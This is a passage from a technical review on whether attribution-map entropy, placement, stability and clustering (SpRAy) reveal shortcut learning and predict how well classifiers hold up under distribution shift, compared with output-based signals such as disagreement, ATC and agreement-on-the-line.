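Adversarial training is another way to change the entropy of maps. An algorithm alters each training picture slightly to cause the largest possible error, and the network learns to classify the altered picture correctly. One common version limits how much each pixel can change ($\ell_\infty$), and another limits the Euclidean length of the whole change ($\ell_2$).

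The per-pixel version makes attribution maps more concentrated. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that it raised the average Gini coefficient of Integrated Gradients maps by 0.06 on handwritten digits, 0.06 on pictures of clothing and 0.08 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 0.8, 4.7 and 0.6 percentage points, respectively. A standard $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights raised the Gini coefficient by at most 0.022 on the same collections.

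Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, confirmed the effect on gradient maps from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. One of their measures was the share of pixels whose gradient lies below a fixed threshold. Adversarial training also shrinks gradients overall, which by itself raises this share, so the measure is weak evidence that the shape of the map has changed. Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on overall scale, also rose and is better evidence. It did not rise with the $\ell_2$ version or with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

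A linear model shows why the type of limit matters. Let $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, so that the gradient map consists of the weights. An attacker who can change every input by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the score of the right answer by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| ,$$

while an attacker with a Euclidean limit of $\varepsilon$ can lower it by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. Among weights that fit the training data equally well, adversarial training favours those that make this loss smallest. Minimising a sum of absolute values tends to set many weights to zero, whereas minimising a sum of squares tends to spread weight over related features. Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, under a training objective closely related to adversarial training. As the network and dataset grow and the limit shrinks, training selects an optimal classifier that balances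 a small average sum of absolute gradients against low complexity.

This preference for few features can still select spurious ones. Suppose $x_1$ is a core feature and $x_2$ is a spurious one that carries the same information in training at three times the amplitude, so $x_2=3x_1$. All weights with $w_1+3w_2=1$ give the same outputs on the training data. The per-pixel attacker does the least damage when $w_1=0$ and $w_2=1/3$. The resulting map has an entropy of 0, with its whole score on the spurious feature. Under the Euclidean limit, the best weights are $w_1=0.1$ and $w_2=0.3$, and the entropy is 0.81. If the core feature had the larger amplitude instead, per-pixel training would put all the weight on it, and the entropy would again be 0.

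*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reached similar conclusions in a linear model with several correlated features. Euclidean adversarial training increased reliance on spurious features, while per-pixel training did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. On five benchmarks, twenty adversarially trained image classifiers generally relied more on backgrounds than ordinary classifiers did, especially when trained with the Euclidean limit. Those trained with the per-pixel limit did comparatively well on one benchmark, which the paper attributes to weaker background correlations in that benchmark's data.

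A developer who used low entropy to choose between an ordinary network and one trained with the per-pixel limit would often choose the network that relies more on backgrounds. But *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) shows that per-pixel training can reduce reliance on spurious features when their correlation with the label is only moderate, and even under an extreme correlation if the core features are easy to learn. More concentrated maps therefore accompany more shortcut learning in some settings and less in others. The comparison also depends on the resolution of the maps, as Bok and colleagues found with CLIP and its robust variants.

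None of these studies compares attribution entropy or sparsity with worst-group accuracy, which is a network's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and spurious feature. The evidence against low entropy as a sign of soundness is therefore indirect, because it combines measurements of sparsity from some studies with measurements of background reliance from others.

### Measuring reliance with noise instead

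Another paper measured background reliance without maps. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines of the main object in about 26,000 photographs. They added random noise to either the object or the background and recorded the network's accuracy in each case. If $a_{\text{fg}}$ is accuracy with a noisy object, $a_{\text{bg}}$ accuracy with a noisy background and $\bar a$ their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

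$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)} .$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, which allows comparisons between networks that tolerate noise to different degrees. For example, accuracies of 0.8 with a noisy background and 0.6 with a noisy object give an RFS of 0.33. A positive value means noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background.

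All the networks classified at least 90% of the clean test pictures correctly, yet their RFS differed considerably. ResNets trained adversarially with the Euclidean limit had a lower RFS than ordinary ResNets, so they were relatively more sensitive to the background. Attribution maps alone did not show the trends found in the noise test. This is a problem for methods based on the placement of attributions, because the outlines were available for both tests. The noise test also needed correct labels, but only for ordinary pictures, not for failures under shift.

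### Overlap with the relevant anatomy

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) compared the placement of attributions with performance under distribution shift. They trained ResNet-18 networks from ten random seeds on three tasks, using masks to mark the part of each image that should matter.

The first task was to tell whether an artificial picture contained one cross or two. In the training pictures, a small box sat in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. The test pictures reversed this. The second task was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in testing, 90% came from the other. The third task was to detect pneumonia, with a similar reversal between X-rays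 taken from the front and from the back. The mask for the heart task was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, and the mask for pneumonia was one or more boxes around the affected areas.

Viviano and colleagues measured overlap by selecting a map's highest-scoring pixels, as many as the mask contained, and dividing the area shared by the selection and the mask by the area covered by either. A perfect match scores 1. If the mask covers a share $q$ of the picture, a random map scores about $q/(2-q)$, which is 0.33 when the mask covers half the picture and 0.05 when it covers a tenth. The lower overlaps on the pneumonia task may therefore partly reflect its smaller masks.

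Besides ordinary training, they tried five methods that use the masks to discourage reliance on the rest of the picture:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal activations for the full and masked pictures.
- The discriminator method trains the network so that a second network cannot tell from its activations whether a picture is masked.
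- GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalise gradients outside the mask.

On the artificial pictures, overlap and AUROC rose together. Ordinary networks learned the position of the box and had an AUROC close to 0 on the test pictures, so they ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. In most of the networks that generalized, the maps no longer highlighted the box.

Networks trained with masks were an exception. They could not learn which corner went with which label, and they generalized well, but their maps still highlighted the box. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside a mask can also respond to similar features outside it. An auditor who saw these maps would probably have rejected a sound network. Clark and colleagues also found high attribution on watermarks in networks that had never seen one.

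The table gives average results for the X-ray tasks under the reversed correlation, with overlap measured on Integrated Gradients maps.

| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Discriminator | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
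| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff had the highest AUROC and the lowest overlap. GradMask matched the best overlap but did no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues also plotted the individual networks and found a positive relation between overlap and AUROC on the artificial pictures, but not on either X-ray task.

The evidence is weaker for the heart task. Across the six averages in the table, the correlation between AUROC and overlap is about 0.5 for the heart and −0.1 for pneumonia, but six points are too few to distinguish either from zero. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and their shifts large, and that a mask cannot exclude a shortcut inside it. If one hospital's X-rays have a different contrast throughout, for instance, a network could identify the hospital from the lungs alone,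 and its maps would still have excellent overlap with the mask.

Their results for ordinary training are more encouraging. They also trained networks on balanced data, in which the hospital or viewing direction did not predict the disease. This raised overlap from 0.33 to 0.42 for the heart and from 0.05 to 0.10 for pneumonia, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.76 respectively. The gaps in overlap are about 2.5 to 3 times the standard deviation between seeds, though the test pictures also differed between the two conditions, which may explain part of the gaps. Still, overlap may be informative when networks differ only in their training data, and uninformative when they also differ in training method. To use overlap this way, an auditor would need masks and a reference model trained by the same method on balanced data.

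The mask-based training methods also relied on labelled data from outside the training distribution, because Viviano and colleagues tuned them on validation images with the reversed correlation. When they instead used validation images with the same correlation as the training data and fixed the strength of the penalty, ActDiff's AUROC on pneumonia fell from 0.68 to 0.33.

### Ranking language models from ten examples

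Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, tested whether attributions can help a developer choose among several models. The developer has ten examples from a new domain and wants to know which of two models will be more accurate there. The simplest approach is to label the ten examples and count each model's correct answers. They compared this with scores, which they call factors, computed from attributions to individual words.

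Two of their tests use sentence pairs designed to defeat a shortcut. In PAWS, a model must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The pairs often contain the same words in a different order, such as "from Rome to Paris" and "from Paris to Rome", so a model that only checks for shared words will label them equivalent. In HANS, a model must decide whether one sentence implies another. In one part, the second sentence is a string of consecutive words from the first. In the other, it is a complete clause from the first, so the model must notice that "unless the doctors ran" does not imply that the doctors ran.

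Each test has its own factor, designed to match the shortcut. The PAWS factor averages the attributions to the swapped words. The factor for the first part of HANS compares attributions to the words that both sentences share, and the factor for the second part is based on control words such as "unless". A factor can be computed without the right answers, but designing one requires knowing how the model will fail on the new data.

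The candidate models had the same architecture but differed in how much they had been fine-tuned on data from the new domain. Singhal and colleagues repeatedly drew ten examples and recorded how often each method picked the better model of a pair. The table compares accuracy on the ten examples with the matching factor, computed with three attribution methods.

| Test | Accuracy on ten examples | Factor with SHAP | Factor with LIME | Factor with Integrated Gradients |
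|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 88.7% | 91.4% | 98.2% | 85.6% |
| HANS, run of words | 90.6% | 91.3% | 88.5% | 85.8% |
| HANS, clause | 81.6% | 87.1% | 79.4% | 79.2% |

With SHAP, the factors beat simple accuracy by 0.7 to 5.5 percentage points, but Singhal and colleagues chose SHAP for their main comparison because it had worked best in these experiments. Only four of the nine combinations in the table beat accuracy. In three artificial tasks, with even more detailed knowledge of the shift, the best factors gained 0.4 to 3.6 points.

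The factors could identify the better of two models when ten labelled examples were too few to do so reliably. In one artificial task, two models had accuracies of 95% and 98% on the new data. Accuracy on ten examples picked the better one 58% of the time, while the factor picked it every time. A developer who understood the shift could therefore use a factor to choose between models with similar accuracy.

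Factors designed without a particular shortcut in mind did much worse. One is the difference between the highest attributions in the two sentences, and another is the difference between the summed attributions. With SHAP, the best general factor picked the better model 74% of the time on PAWS, 69% on the first part of HANS and 75% on the second, well below simple accuracy each time. These general factors are closer to what a label-free warning would have to use, because its user would not know the shortcut.

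A signal can also track accuracy closely but in the opposite direction to the one expected. On PAWS, choosing the more confident model was right only 9% of the time, so choosing the less confident one would have been right about 91% of the time, nearly as often as the best SHAP factor. On the two parts of HANS, choosing the more confident model was right 40% and 53% of the time. Without labels from the new domain, a developer could not have known to reverse the rule for PAWS.

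Comparing models with different architectures made this problem worse. On PAWS, the difference between the two sentences' total attributions identified the more accurate model in every sample for one pair of models and in no sample for two other pairs. It distinguished the architectures very reliably, but did not reliably indicate which was more accurate.

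## Does stable attribution predict generalization better than stable output?

Unlike entropy and placement, which describe a single map, attribution stability measures how little a map changes when something that should not matter changes. A network that has learned a real regularity should find it again after retraining, whereas one that has fitted accidental patterns in its training data may not. But retraining can also change a network's outputs, and comparing outputs takes less compute than comparing maps. Attribution stability is therefore worth computing only if it predicts generalization better than output stability does, or improves the prediction when the two are combined.

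### Small changes, new seeds and new training samples

Let $\Phi(\theta,x)$ be the attribution map for input $x$ from a network with weights $\theta$, and let $d$ be a distance between maps. Instability under small input changes, across random seeds and across training samples can then be written as

$$A_{\text{input}}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert\Phi(\theta,x)-\Phi(\theta,x+\delta)\rVert_2,$$

$$A_{\text{seed}}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\,d\bigl(\Phi(\theta,x),\Phi(\theta',x)\bigr),$$

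$$A_{\text{sample}}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{D,D'}\,d\bigl(\bar\Phi_D(x),\bar\Phi_{D'}(x)\bigr).$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the input, $\theta$ and $\theta'$ come from training on the same data with different seeds, and $\bar\Phi_D$ is the average map over seeds for networks trained on sample $D$. Low values mean stable maps.

A model's attribution maps can be stable across inputs but vary across training seeds. The earlier linear model $f(x)=a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2$ has the same gradient map for every input, so $A_{\text{input}}$ is zero, but training with another seed may produce a different $a$ and therefore a different map.

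Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, penalise $A_{\text{input}}$ during training, choosing $\delta$ to raise the network's loss as much as possible. They add a matching penalty on changes in the output. They warn that a very stable map can still highlight a misleading region.

Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, define the output counterparts of the other two measures:

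$$C=\mathbb{E}_D\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}\bigl(f(\theta,x)\,\Vert\,f(\theta',x)\bigr),\qquad S=\mathbb{E}_{D,D'}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}\bigl(\bar f_D(x)\,\Vert\,\bar f_{D'}(x)\bigr).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. Johnson and Zhang call $C$ inconsistency and $S$ instability. Anyone who can retrain the network can estimate both on unlabelled inputs.

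### Maps from networks trained on different folds

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, measured how stable attribution maps are when the training sample changes. They split a dataset into five folds and trained five networks, each on four of the folds. For each image, they compared the map from the network that had not trained on it with the maps from the others. They defined the distance $\delta$ between two maps as one minus the absolute value of their Spearman correlation.

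They put a distance in the set $S^{=}$ if both networks classified the picture correctly and in $S^{\neq}$ if exactly one did, and discarded it if both were wrong. Mean generalizability is

$$\text{MeGe}=\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{|S^{=}|}\sum_{\delta\in S^{=}}\delta\Bigr)^{-1},$$

so a high value means that a map changes little when its picture is left out of training. Relative consistency is

$$\text{ReCo}=\max_{\gamma}\bigl[P(S^{=}\mid\delta\le\gamma)+P(S^{\neq}\mid\delta>\gamma)\bigr]-1 .$$

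ReCo equals 1 if some threshold $\gamma$ on the distance perfectly separates the two sets. Both ReCo and MeGe require ground-truth labels, and ReCo also requires labelled errors. A label-free version of MeGe could compare maps wherever two networks give the same answer, but Fel and colleagues did not test one.

They tested the measures with seven attribution methods on images from 50 ImageNet classes, CIFAR-10, satellite images and pictures of clothing. They added noise to the weights of 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers in some networks, and trained others with 5%, 10% or 30% of the labels wrong. Both measures fell as the amount of noise or the share of wrong labels increased. Fidelity, which measures how well attributions match the change in output when pixels are removed, hardly changed.

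So both scores tracked damage to what the networks had learned. But that damage should also make the networks' answers less accurate and consistent, and Fel and colleagues did not compare their scores with output agreement. They also planted no shortcuts and did not test accuracy under distribution shift.

In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, they compared ResNet-18 with networks whose output cannot change faster than their input. All the networks had similar accuracy, about 78%. With plain gradients, ReCo was 0.15 for ResNet-18 and 0.81 for the constrained networks. With Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, it was 0.49 for ResNet-18 and 0.24 for the constrained networks. Which type scored higher therefore depended on the attribution method, but both results suggest that stability can differ greatly between types of network with similar ordinary accuracy.

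The published MeGe values are also hard to interpret. The stated distance lies between 0 and 1, so MeGe cannot be below 0.5, yet the ImageNet results include 0.36 and 0.40. The calculation must have used a different scale. Fel and colleagues note that multiplying gradients by the input can raise MeGe, because the input image then dominates both maps.

### Every seed may learn the same shortcut

Suppose a bird's beak and wing are equally good core features, and each seed leads a network to rely on one of them at random. Two sound networks will then highlight the same feature only half the time. If a watermark is easier to learn than either feature, every network may rely on it regardless of seed, and their maps will then always agree. A developer who selected for stable maps would therefore choose a network that relies on the watermark over one that relies on the beak or wing.

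The opposite rule would not work either, because a task with only one good core feature also gives stable maps. In this example, stability across seeds measures how many different solutions training tends to reach.

Good evidence shows that sound models can have unstable maps. Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They describe a credit model in which income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and each ranks as the most important feature in about half of 20 retraining runs. This instability does not make either feature spurious. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP attributions on 24 tabular datasets and found that those from different neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.55.

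Experiments also support the claim that networks reliably learn easy shortcuts. In *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), Murali, Puli and colleagues trained networks on images that joined two small pictures, one core and one spurious, each of which fully determined the label in training. They then blanked out the spurious picture and measured accuracy over four runs. When the core picture showed clothing and the spurious one showed a digit, which is easier to classify, accuracy was 50.8% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so every run had learned the shortcut. When the spurious picture was a photograph, which is harder to classify than clothing, accuracy was 99%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that networks relied almost exclusively on simple confounders such as background brightness.

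However, training runs can differ in how much they rely on even an easy shortcut. In another of Murali and colleagues' datasets, the spurious half carried a white patch for one class, the easiest feature they tested. Accuracy without the spurious half averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so some runs relied on the patch much more than others. Maps can also vary when reliance does not. In Zhou and colleagues' text models, the share of attention on the planted words varied widely, although every network had to use those words.

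*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* gives some support for attribution maps themselves. The correlations that indicated a shortcut stayed highly stable when the networks were retrained from new seeds. However, those correlations summarise whole datasets by region, and the stability test did not compare these networks with a matching set that had not learned a shortcut.

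The closest test of the argument is a bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), which measured outputs instead of attribution maps. Hidayat placed handwritten digits on photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of $N$ backgrounds, so the background alone identified the digit, and a larger $N$ made this shortcut harder to learn. The main test shuffled the backgrounds among the digits. Hidayat compared single networks with ensembles that averaged the predictions of up to eight networks trained from different seeds.

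| Backgrounds per digit | One network's accuracy | Accuracy of eight averaged | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Very low | Little or no gain | Nearly always followed the background |
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% | Still often followed it |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% | Differed enough for averaging to help |
| 32 or more | Above 91% | Small gain | Mostly recognised the digit |

Two networks must agree on nearly every picture if both follow the background on nearly every picture, and on at least 82% of pictures if each is right more than 91% of the time. Agreement on the shuffled pictures is therefore high for both the worst and the best networks, and a rule that treats agreement as a sign of soundness would accept both.

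The boundaries depend on how the networks are trained. With eight backgrounds, replacing squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, lowered a single network's accuracy by 33 points.

*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) reports that ensembles help with spurious features shared by several classes rather than those tied to one wrong class, as a sea background is to ships. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that ensemble members with highly correlated solutions show little spread even when their shared prediction is wrong.

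### What the answers alone can predict

Johnson and Zhang tested whether $C$ and $S$ track the generalization gap, which is the difference between a network's loss on test data and on training data. They proved that, under certain conditions, the expected gap is at most

$$2\gamma\sqrt{\frac{(C+S)\,I}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $I$ the mutual information between the weights and the training data, and $\gamma$ a constant that depends on the loss.

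For each training procedure, they drew four separate training sets and trained eight networks on each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or four on each for ImageNet. $C+S$ correlated positively with the gap on all three datasets when training ended with little randomness, for example because the learning rate had shrunk towards zero. Otherwise, it predicted the gap only among procedures with the same learning rate. $C$ alone predicted the gap almost as well and requires only one training set.

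They measured the gap on new data from the training distribution. If every cat in that distribution has a watermark, a network that relies on the watermark can have a gap near zero and give the same answers from every seed. Both measurements would be correct, but the animal shelter could not tell from them that the network will fail on its photographs.

A simpler signal is how often two networks trained from different seeds disagree. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) shows that this rate matches the expected test error if the ensemble of all seeds is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the inputs that 80% of the seeds label "cat" are cats. A network trained from a random seed is then as likely to disagree with another such network as with the true label. On photographs without watermarks, however, two networks that recognize cats by a watermark would both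 misclassify every cat and never disagree.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses confidence instead. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) needs labelled data from the old distribution and unlabelled data from the new one. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples below the threshold equals the model's error rate on those examples. The share of new examples below the same threshold is the estimated error rate on the new data.

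The table compares the average estimation error, in percentage points, with that of the disagreement method. The ATC figures use the entropy of the predicted class probabilities as the confidence score, after calibration on the old data.

| New data | Disagreement between two seeds | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 4.77 | 2.85 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.87 | 1.59 |
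| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 9.87 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.56 | 18.26 |

ATC was better in every row, but its errors were large when the new data contained subgroups missing from training. Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift.

ATC can still estimate error accurately when a shortcut weakens, if the old data include some exceptions to the shortcut. Suppose a core feature is spread evenly between 0.2 and 2 for one class and between −0.2 and −2 for the other, while a spurious feature is 1 or −1. A classifier predicts the class from the sign of the two features' sum. It makes mistakes only when the features have opposite signs, and then 44% of the time. If they conflict in 10% of the old data, the error rate is 4.4%, and ATC sets its threshold at an absolute sum of 0.4.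 If they conflict in half the new data, the true error rate and ATC's estimate are both 22%.

If the features never conflict in the old data, the error rate there is zero, and every threshold from 0 to 1.2 fits it equally well. On the same new data, these thresholds give estimates from 0% to 50%. Garg and colleagues' guarantee for this kind of problem does not cover this case because it assumes that the correlation in the old data is imperfect. Confidence can also mislead in practice. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) found that better-calibrated language models tended to rely more on shortcuts.

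Many networks together can give more information than two. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied eight distribution shifts, using 50 networks for one and at least 150 for each of the others. They found that when accuracies on old and new data fall along a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree usually fall along nearly the same line. The line holds after a probit transform, which stretches values near 0 and 1. A developer can therefore estimate the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ from unlabelled data and use them to predict accuracy:

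$$\text{probit}(\text{Acc}_{\text{new}})\approx a\,\text{probit}(\text{Acc}_{\text{old}})+b .$$

The $R^2$ of the agreement line was above 0.97 for six of the shifts, but 0.23 for cancer tissue and 0.42 for wildlife photographs. Accuracy did not follow a tight line on those two either, so a poor fit for agreement can warn, without labels, that accuracy may not follow a line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) cautions that neither line holds under every shift. If every network's predictions follow the watermark perfectly, the networks agree completely on both old and new data, which leaves no line to fit.

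A single network can provide a signal if its inputs are transformed. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, rotated pictures or removed their colour and computed the effective invariance

$$\text{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_t} & \text{if the predicted class stays the same,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat p$ and $\hat p_t$ are the confidences before and after the change. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 in the same class, EI is 0.6. Across 150 ImageNet networks, the correlation between average EI and accuracy exceeded 0.91 for rotation on the test sets shown, including several with shifted data. For loss of colour, it exceeded 0.84. A common measure of the distance between the two outputs did well on ordinary ImageNet pictures (−0.86) but poorly on three shifted sets (between −0.30 and 0.13).

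These correlations are impressive, but the networks ranged from old designs to ones pretrained on far more data, so EI may partly reflect general quality. EI can reveal a shortcut only if the transformation disrupts it. Removing colour would expose a network that relies on coloured backgrounds, but might not affect one that relies on a grey watermark. It would also lower the score of a sound network that uses colour to tell lemons from limes. Deng and colleagues note that networks designed to ignore rotation may not fit the correlation.

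### Signals from inside the network

Signals that detect unusually simple solutions do not require networks to disagree, so they can respond even when every available example contains the shortcut. *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) estimated an upper bound on $I(X;Z)$, the information that a network's representation $Z$ retains about the input $X$. This information may be low when a network relies only on a watermark, because the network can discard most of the picture.

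In one experiment, networks were trained to separate odd from even digits after a white patch was added to all the even ones. The mutual information rose at first and then fell sharply, while the loss on clean test data increased. When only some even digits had the patch, the fall was smaller. In portraits where hair colour matched the recorded gender, mutual information also settled at a lower level than in training without the shortcut. The estimates apply only to infinitely wide networks. The evidence also consists of comparisons with training on clean data, so an auditor without such a reference would not know what level to expect.

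At each layer of a network, Murali and colleagues classified an input by the labels of the training examples with the most similar internal representations. The input's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this classification no longer changes. Measuring it uses training labels but no labelled test failures.

Adding a white patch whose position indicated the class of handwritten Japanese characters lowered the average depth from 5.25 to 1.06. In chest X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung often already have a drain to treat it. The average depth was 53 in a dataset where every such patient had a drain and 75 in one where none did. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.74 for those without. Peaks at early layers appeared within the first two passes through the training data.

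Shallow depth is suspicious only if the task should be hard. Ordinary handwritten digits with no planted shortcut had an average depth of 2.2. Murali and colleagues therefore relied on knowing that doctors find the diagnosis difficult, then used Grad-CAM to see what the early layers were responding to. Treating shallow depth as a warning, like treating low attribution entropy as one, requires some prior idea of what a sound solution looks like.

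### Whether map stability adds information

None of these studies shows that attribution stability helps predict generalization once output stability is known. Fel and colleagues compared map stability with fidelity, while Johnson and Zhang, Garg and colleagues, Baek and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues tested signals based on outputs. Denain and Steinhardt used variation between seeds only to decide how unusual a suspect network's map was. A direct test would measure both kinds of stability on many networks and check whether adding map stability improves predictions of accuracy under distribution shift for held-out networks.

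ReCo gives a reason to doubt that the improvement would always be large. A high ReCo means that the distance between two networks' maps largely reveals whether both networks are right or only one is. When only one is right, their answers differ, which is visible without computing a map. On ImageNet, the highest ReCo shown was 0.59, for RISE, a method that covers random parts of the picture. SmoothGrad's was 0.02, so the distances between its maps may reflect other information, but they may also reflect noise.

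Attribution maps could add information that outputs lack when networks give the same answers but use different features, such as when one uses only a bird's shape and another only a watermark that always accompanies it. Maps that differed across seeds would then show, before any shifted data arrived, that the training data do not determine which feature a network will use. They would not show which network avoids the shortcut, and maps would also differ if one network used the beak and another the wing. If every seed led to the watermark, the maps would agree, and comparing them across seeds would not reveal the shortcut.

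Hidayat's digits would be a good test of this. With eight backgrounds per digit, the networks remained accurate on pictures like those in training, but differed enough on shuffled pictures that averaging across networks raised accuracy by 17 points. An experimenter could check whether disagreement between the networks' attribution maps on the ordinary pictures predicts their differences on the shuffled ones better than the small differences in confidence do.

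## Searching many attribution maps for clusters and outliers

Comparing maps across seeds requires several trained networks, but an auditor with only one can still compare that network's maps for different pictures. A network that recognises most horses by their shape and some by a source tag should produce two kinds of horse map. If the maps fall into separate groups, the auditor can tell the two kinds apart even when neither has unusual entropy. A person can then look at a few examples from each group instead of thousands of maps.

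### How spectral relevance analysis works

Lapuschkin and colleagues call their version of this idea spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It handles one class at a time, first computing an LRP map for every picture of the class and then shrinking the maps to a common size. The researchers used a 20 × 20 grid, adding up the scores within each cell, and got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

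The third step links each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, where $k=\log n$ for $n$ pictures. Let $W_{ij}=1$ if either of maps $i$ and $j$ is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links, the graph Laplacian is

$$L=D-W .$$

The smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is always 0, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually share a few links, which turn some of the zeros into small positive numbers. The fourth step is therefore to look for an eigengap, a large jump from one eigenvalue to the next. A jump after the third eigenvalue suggests three groups.

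Suppose there are four maps, two that highlight a tag and two that highlight a horse, with one link inside each pair. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of weight 0.1 between the pairs changes them to 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10, and the jump still comes after the second eigenvalue. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalized form of $L$, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.

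A standard clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors to assign each map to a group, and a person inspects the groups. SpRAy needs class labels to pick out the horse pictures, but it doesn't need labelled test failures, masks or reference models.

The choice of $k$ limits how small a group can be, because each map in a group of $k$ or fewer must link to at least one map outside the group. With 300 pictures and a natural logarithm, $k$ is about 6, so a shortcut that the network uses on only five pictures cannot form a separate group.

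### Horses, source tags and padded aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. Their average precision on horses was almost the same (80.5% and 81.6%). Someone comparing only the scores would have looked into birds, where the gap was 35 points, rather than horses.

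The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps jumped after the third and again after the fourth. For the deep network's maps and for the photographs, the largest jump came after the first, which suggests a single group. The extra groups therefore came from how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs, and clustering the photographs would not have revealed them.

The classifier recognised horses in four ways. One group of maps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. The remaining two groups highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

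Lapuschkin and colleagues checked that the tag mattered by editing it out of a horse picture, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". These tests are essential because Clark and colleagues found that maps can highlight a conspicuous watermark whatever its role in training.

The aeroplane class is a better test of the search method than the horse class, because the researchers had already found the horse tag by looking at individual maps. The deep network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. Large eigengaps led the researchers to a group of maps that highlighted the padding, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin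 and colleagues report that they had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand.

These cases show that the search can find real shortcuts that nobody had planted. They can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate, because the paper does not report how often a large eigengap led to nothing of interest.

### A test with known groups

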